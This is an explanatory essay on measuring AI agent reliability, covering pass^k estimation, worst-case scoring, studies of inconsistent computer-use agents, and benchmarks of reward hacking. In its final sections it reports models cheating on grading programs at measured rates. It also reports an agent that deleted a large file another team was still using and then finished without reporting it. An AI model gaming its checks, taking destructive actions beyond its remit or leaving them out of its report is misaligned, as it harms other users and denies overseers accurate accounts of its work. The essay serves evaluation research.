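An agent may complete many more tasks at least once than it completes every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. On the other tasks it completed at least once, about 42% of the total, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

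If a task succeeds independently with probability $p$ each time, its pass^k is $p^k$. The tester doesn't know $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, and estimates pass^k as

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 8$, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one of them avoids both failures. The estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%.

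A simpler calculation treats the observed 80% as the true success rate and gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The table compares the two calculations for an agent whose true success rate is 80%.

| Successes in 10 runs | Probability | Estimate from groups of 8 | Observed rate to the power 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
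| Average over many tests | | **16.8%** | 28.7% |

The first estimate is right on average. The second is much too high because a lucky set of runs raises an eighth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. The 2.2% looks harsh because it balances the scores of 20% or 100% that the same agent gets in tests with 9 or 10 successes.

The estimate is right on average but imprecise. One more success would have raised it from 2.2% to 20%, and two more to 100%. Its standard deviation is 30 percentage points, while the true value is 16.8%. At $k = 2$, the standard deviation would be 20 points and the true value 64%. When $k$ equals $n$, each task scores either 0 or 1.

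Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise. With 100 tasks like this one, the standard error at $k = 8$ would be 3 points. But finding the worst task requires looking at each task separately, and ten runs are too few for that.

### An average over tasks

Testers estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results across tasks. The final score penalizes failures in repeated runs of the same task, but because it is an average, high scores on some tasks can offset low scores on others.

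| Agent | Success rate | pass^1 | pass^8 | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100% on nine tasks, 0% on one | 90% | **90%** | 0% |
| J | 95% on every task | **95%** | 66% | **95%** |

J has the higher mean and the better worst task, but H has the higher pass^k for every $k$ from 3 upwards. H would suit a company that can send the tenth task to a person, while J would suit one that has to rely on the agent for all ten.

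Taking the minimum over tasks isn't a good alternative for most benchmarks. The GPT-5 agent failed all ten runs on about 22% of OSWorld tasks, so its worst-task score is 0. An agent that solved all but one of the tasks would also score 0, so the minimum can't distinguish between the two.

Testers could instead look for the worst version of each task and then average over tasks:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\min_{e}\; p_{t,e}$$

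Here $p_{t,e}$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$ under version $e$, such as a particular paraphrase. An impossible task lowers this score by the same amount for every agent, and the other tasks still affect it. But random variation between runs makes the measured score too low. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time under each of five wordings, and the tester runs each wording five times, the lowest of the five observed rates will average about 59%.

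### Why computer-use agents are inconsistent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of inconsistency by changing one thing at a time and running each task three times. The table shows pass^3 for agents based on three models, with the ordinary success rate in brackets.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% (57.6%) | 61.2% (70.2%) | 35.7% (50.8%) |
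| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% (56.1%) | 55.7% (67.5%) | 35.5% (51.6%) |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% (68.1%) | 67.3% (73.1%) | 38.2% (55.5%) |
| Retries without specific feedback | 55.7% (64.5%) | 66.8% (73.2%) | 49.6% (62.3%) |
| Retries with specific feedback | **63.2% (73.0%)** | **70.6% (77.4%)** | **63.4% (72.7%)** |

In the second row, one of the three runs uses the original environment and the other two use versions with cosmetic differences. A task counts towards pass^3 only if the agent succeeds in all three versions. The probability of that is the product of the agent's success rates in the three versions, which can't exceed the lowest of the three. This row's pass^3 is therefore a lower bound on the agent's worst-version score, which is its success rate in each task's worst version, averaged over tasks. The ordinary success rate is an upper bound. Ignoring sampling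 error, the GPT-5 agent's worst-version score is between 41.6% and 56.1%, and the Claude agent's is between 55.7% and 67.5%.

The cosmetic changes themselves did modest damage. The Claude agent had a statistically significant net loss of 20 consistently solved tasks. The GPT-5 agent had a net loss of 10, which could be chance. These net figures don't show how many tasks changed in each direction.

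Unclear instructions seem to matter more. Suppose a user asks for a chart and the grading program accepts it only on a separate sheet. An agent that sometimes puts it there and sometimes doesn't will look unreliable, although both readings of the request are reasonable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the grading programs to rewrite the instructions so that they stated what would be checked, and pass^3 rose by 12 points for GPT-5, 6 for Claude and 2.5 for Kimi. These gains therefore apply when the agent knows exactly what will be checked. Real users often don't know exactly what they want until they see the result.

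Feedback after a failed attempt helped even more. A second language model, playing the user, compared the agent's actions with the grading results and explained what was missing. The agent could retry up to five times, so the last row of the table shows how well it performs when someone checks its work and sends it back, not how well it would perform unsupervised.

Randomness in the model's own choices explains only part of the variation between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller agents by having them always pick the likeliest action, which helps only if that action is right. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for an agent based on Qwen. OpenCUA's ordinary success rate in this test was 25.9%, well above its pass^3. The two figures would have been equal if the runs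 had been identical, so something outside the model must still have varied, perhaps how quickly windows opened.

Removing the randomness and giving these agents one fixed plan for all runs of a task brought Qwen's pass^3 back to 21.9%, no higher than its original score. For the stronger models, the researchers started from the clearer instructions, extracted plans and refined them over two rounds. This raised pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, while Claude's went from 67.3% to 66.2%. Better plans can apparently make an agent more consistent, though not every agent needs them.

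### Did reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks contain errors, such as wrong answer keys. Twelve metrics cover four dimensions of reliability.

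| Dimension | Question | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs turn out alike? | $(2p-1)^2$ for a task with success rate $p$, averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it has failed? | Squared gap between stated confidence and outcome |
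| Safety | How often and how badly does the agent break rules? | Share of tasks with a violation, multiplied by average severity |

None of these scores measures the worst case. Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, and its success rate stays at 80% under four paraphrases but drops to 40% under a fifth. Its average over the five paraphrases is 72%, which gives a robustness of 0.9 (72/80), while using only the worst paraphrase would give 0.5 (40/80).

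Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. But the safety score is also an average. A severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A company worried about leaked customer data would need to see the severe cases separately, and the researchers report violations by severity for τ-bench. Severe violations there were rare, and the newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was making wrong charges or refunds.

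Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it distinguished successes from failures no better than before. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Most agents handled faults and format changes well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. The faults and format changes may have been too mild to reveal differences between agents, and each benchmark used only one agent design.

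These metrics deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, so "reliability barely improved" is easy to misread. If an agent's accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, and its accuracy on reworded tasks rises from 38% to 76%, its robustness stays at 0.95 even though users would see far fewer failures. Consistency can even fall as an agent improves. A task that always fails has a consistency of 1, and if the agent learns to solve it half the time, the consistency drops to 0. Some of the flat trend may therefore come from agents that began to solve hard tasks some of the time after always failing them.

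The results still matter for deployment. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant because a person checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Twenty-five ways to cheat

Pass^k also depends on the program that decides whether a run succeeded. An agent that fools that program every time gets a perfect score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security startup, includes a benchmark for this kind of reward hacking. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

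*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

With 25 equally weighted scenarios, the cheating rate in the worst scenario is at most 25 times the average, so the average limits the worst rate only when it is below 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's average was low enough that it can't have cheated in more than about 20% of runs in any scenario. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both averaged 4.1%, which could mean cheating about 4% of the time in every scenario, or every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24. The difference matters to a developer whose product resembles that one scenario.

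The headline scores don't show which environment is a model's worst. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also publishes the data for each model in each of the 11 environments that contain the scenarios, so readers can find the worst one. However, a figure for an environment with several scenarios is still an average and could hide a bad result in one of them. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, but also harder for outsiders to judge whether the worst scenario is realistic.

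Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario only five times, so a published result for the worst scenario would also need careful interpretation. A model that cheats 10% of the time in one variant has a 59% chance of not cheating in any of the five runs. Even averaged over all the scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The choice of scenarios also affects the average. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* covers CheatBench, a similar benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least on it, but at a rate of 11% instead of 4.1%, and the next best model's rate was 39%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. If so, the wording of the request is part of the environment here too,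 and a tester who always includes such an instruction will miss how the agent behaves without it.

Even low cheating rates add up over repeated chances, so pass^k can also be applied to honesty, with $k$ set by how much work the agent does. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If each chance carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances. At 4.1%, the probability would be over 98%.

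### What training for pass^k would reward

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that developers optimise agents for reliability as well as capability. The choice of measure would matter a great deal, because training for pass^k favours tasks the agent already does well, while training for the worst case favours the task it does worst. A task with success rate $p$ contributes $p^k$ to the pass^k score, and a small increase in $p$ raises that contribution by about $k\,p^{k-1}$ times the increase. The table shows the effect of one extra percentage point of success at $k = 8$.

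| Current success rate | Gain in the task's pass^8 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5.6 points |
| 80% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 0.06 points |
| 20% | 0.0001 points |

Training for pass^8 would therefore mostly improve the agent on tasks it can nearly do, with little effect on the ones where it does badly. A company may want that if it will use the agent only for tasks the agent has mastered. Training on the minimum or on CVaR over tasks would instead focus on the tasks with the lowest success rates.

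Those tasks may be as poor a source of training data as unsolvable mazes. Agent training commonly rewards successful runs, and a task the agent never completes produces no runs to reward.

Worst-group training is a compromise in which the developer sorts tasks into groups, for example by language or type of customer, and gives more weight to the group with the lowest average success rate. A whole group rarely has a success rate of zero, so the agent still gets some successful runs to learn from. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance, and a group can have a high average even if the agent does badly on one of its tasks. Another option would be to take tasks the agent can already do and train on the wording of each that it handles worst. The agent's success with the original wording shows that it can do the task, so a low success rate on a paraphrase is a weakness that training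 could plausibly fix.
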